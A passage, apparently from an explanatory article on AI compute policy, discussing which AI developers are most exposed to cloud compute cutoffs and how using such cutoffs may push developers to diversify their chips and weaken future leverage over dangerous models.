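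A new American company partway through a huge training run, with one provider and no chips of its own, meets all these conditions. Moonshot meets some of them, and its delay may last six months or more. Google and a small group running a published model meet almost none, for opposite reasons.

Cutoffs can also change these conditions, because each one gives other developers a reason to buy their own chips or add a supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic were already reportedly interested in investing in their own computing, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. Chan expects the November rule to widen the gap between Chinese and American models at first, but to leave China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. A government or provider that uses its power to cut off customers in a minor dispute may therefore have less of that power when a dangerous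 model appears.
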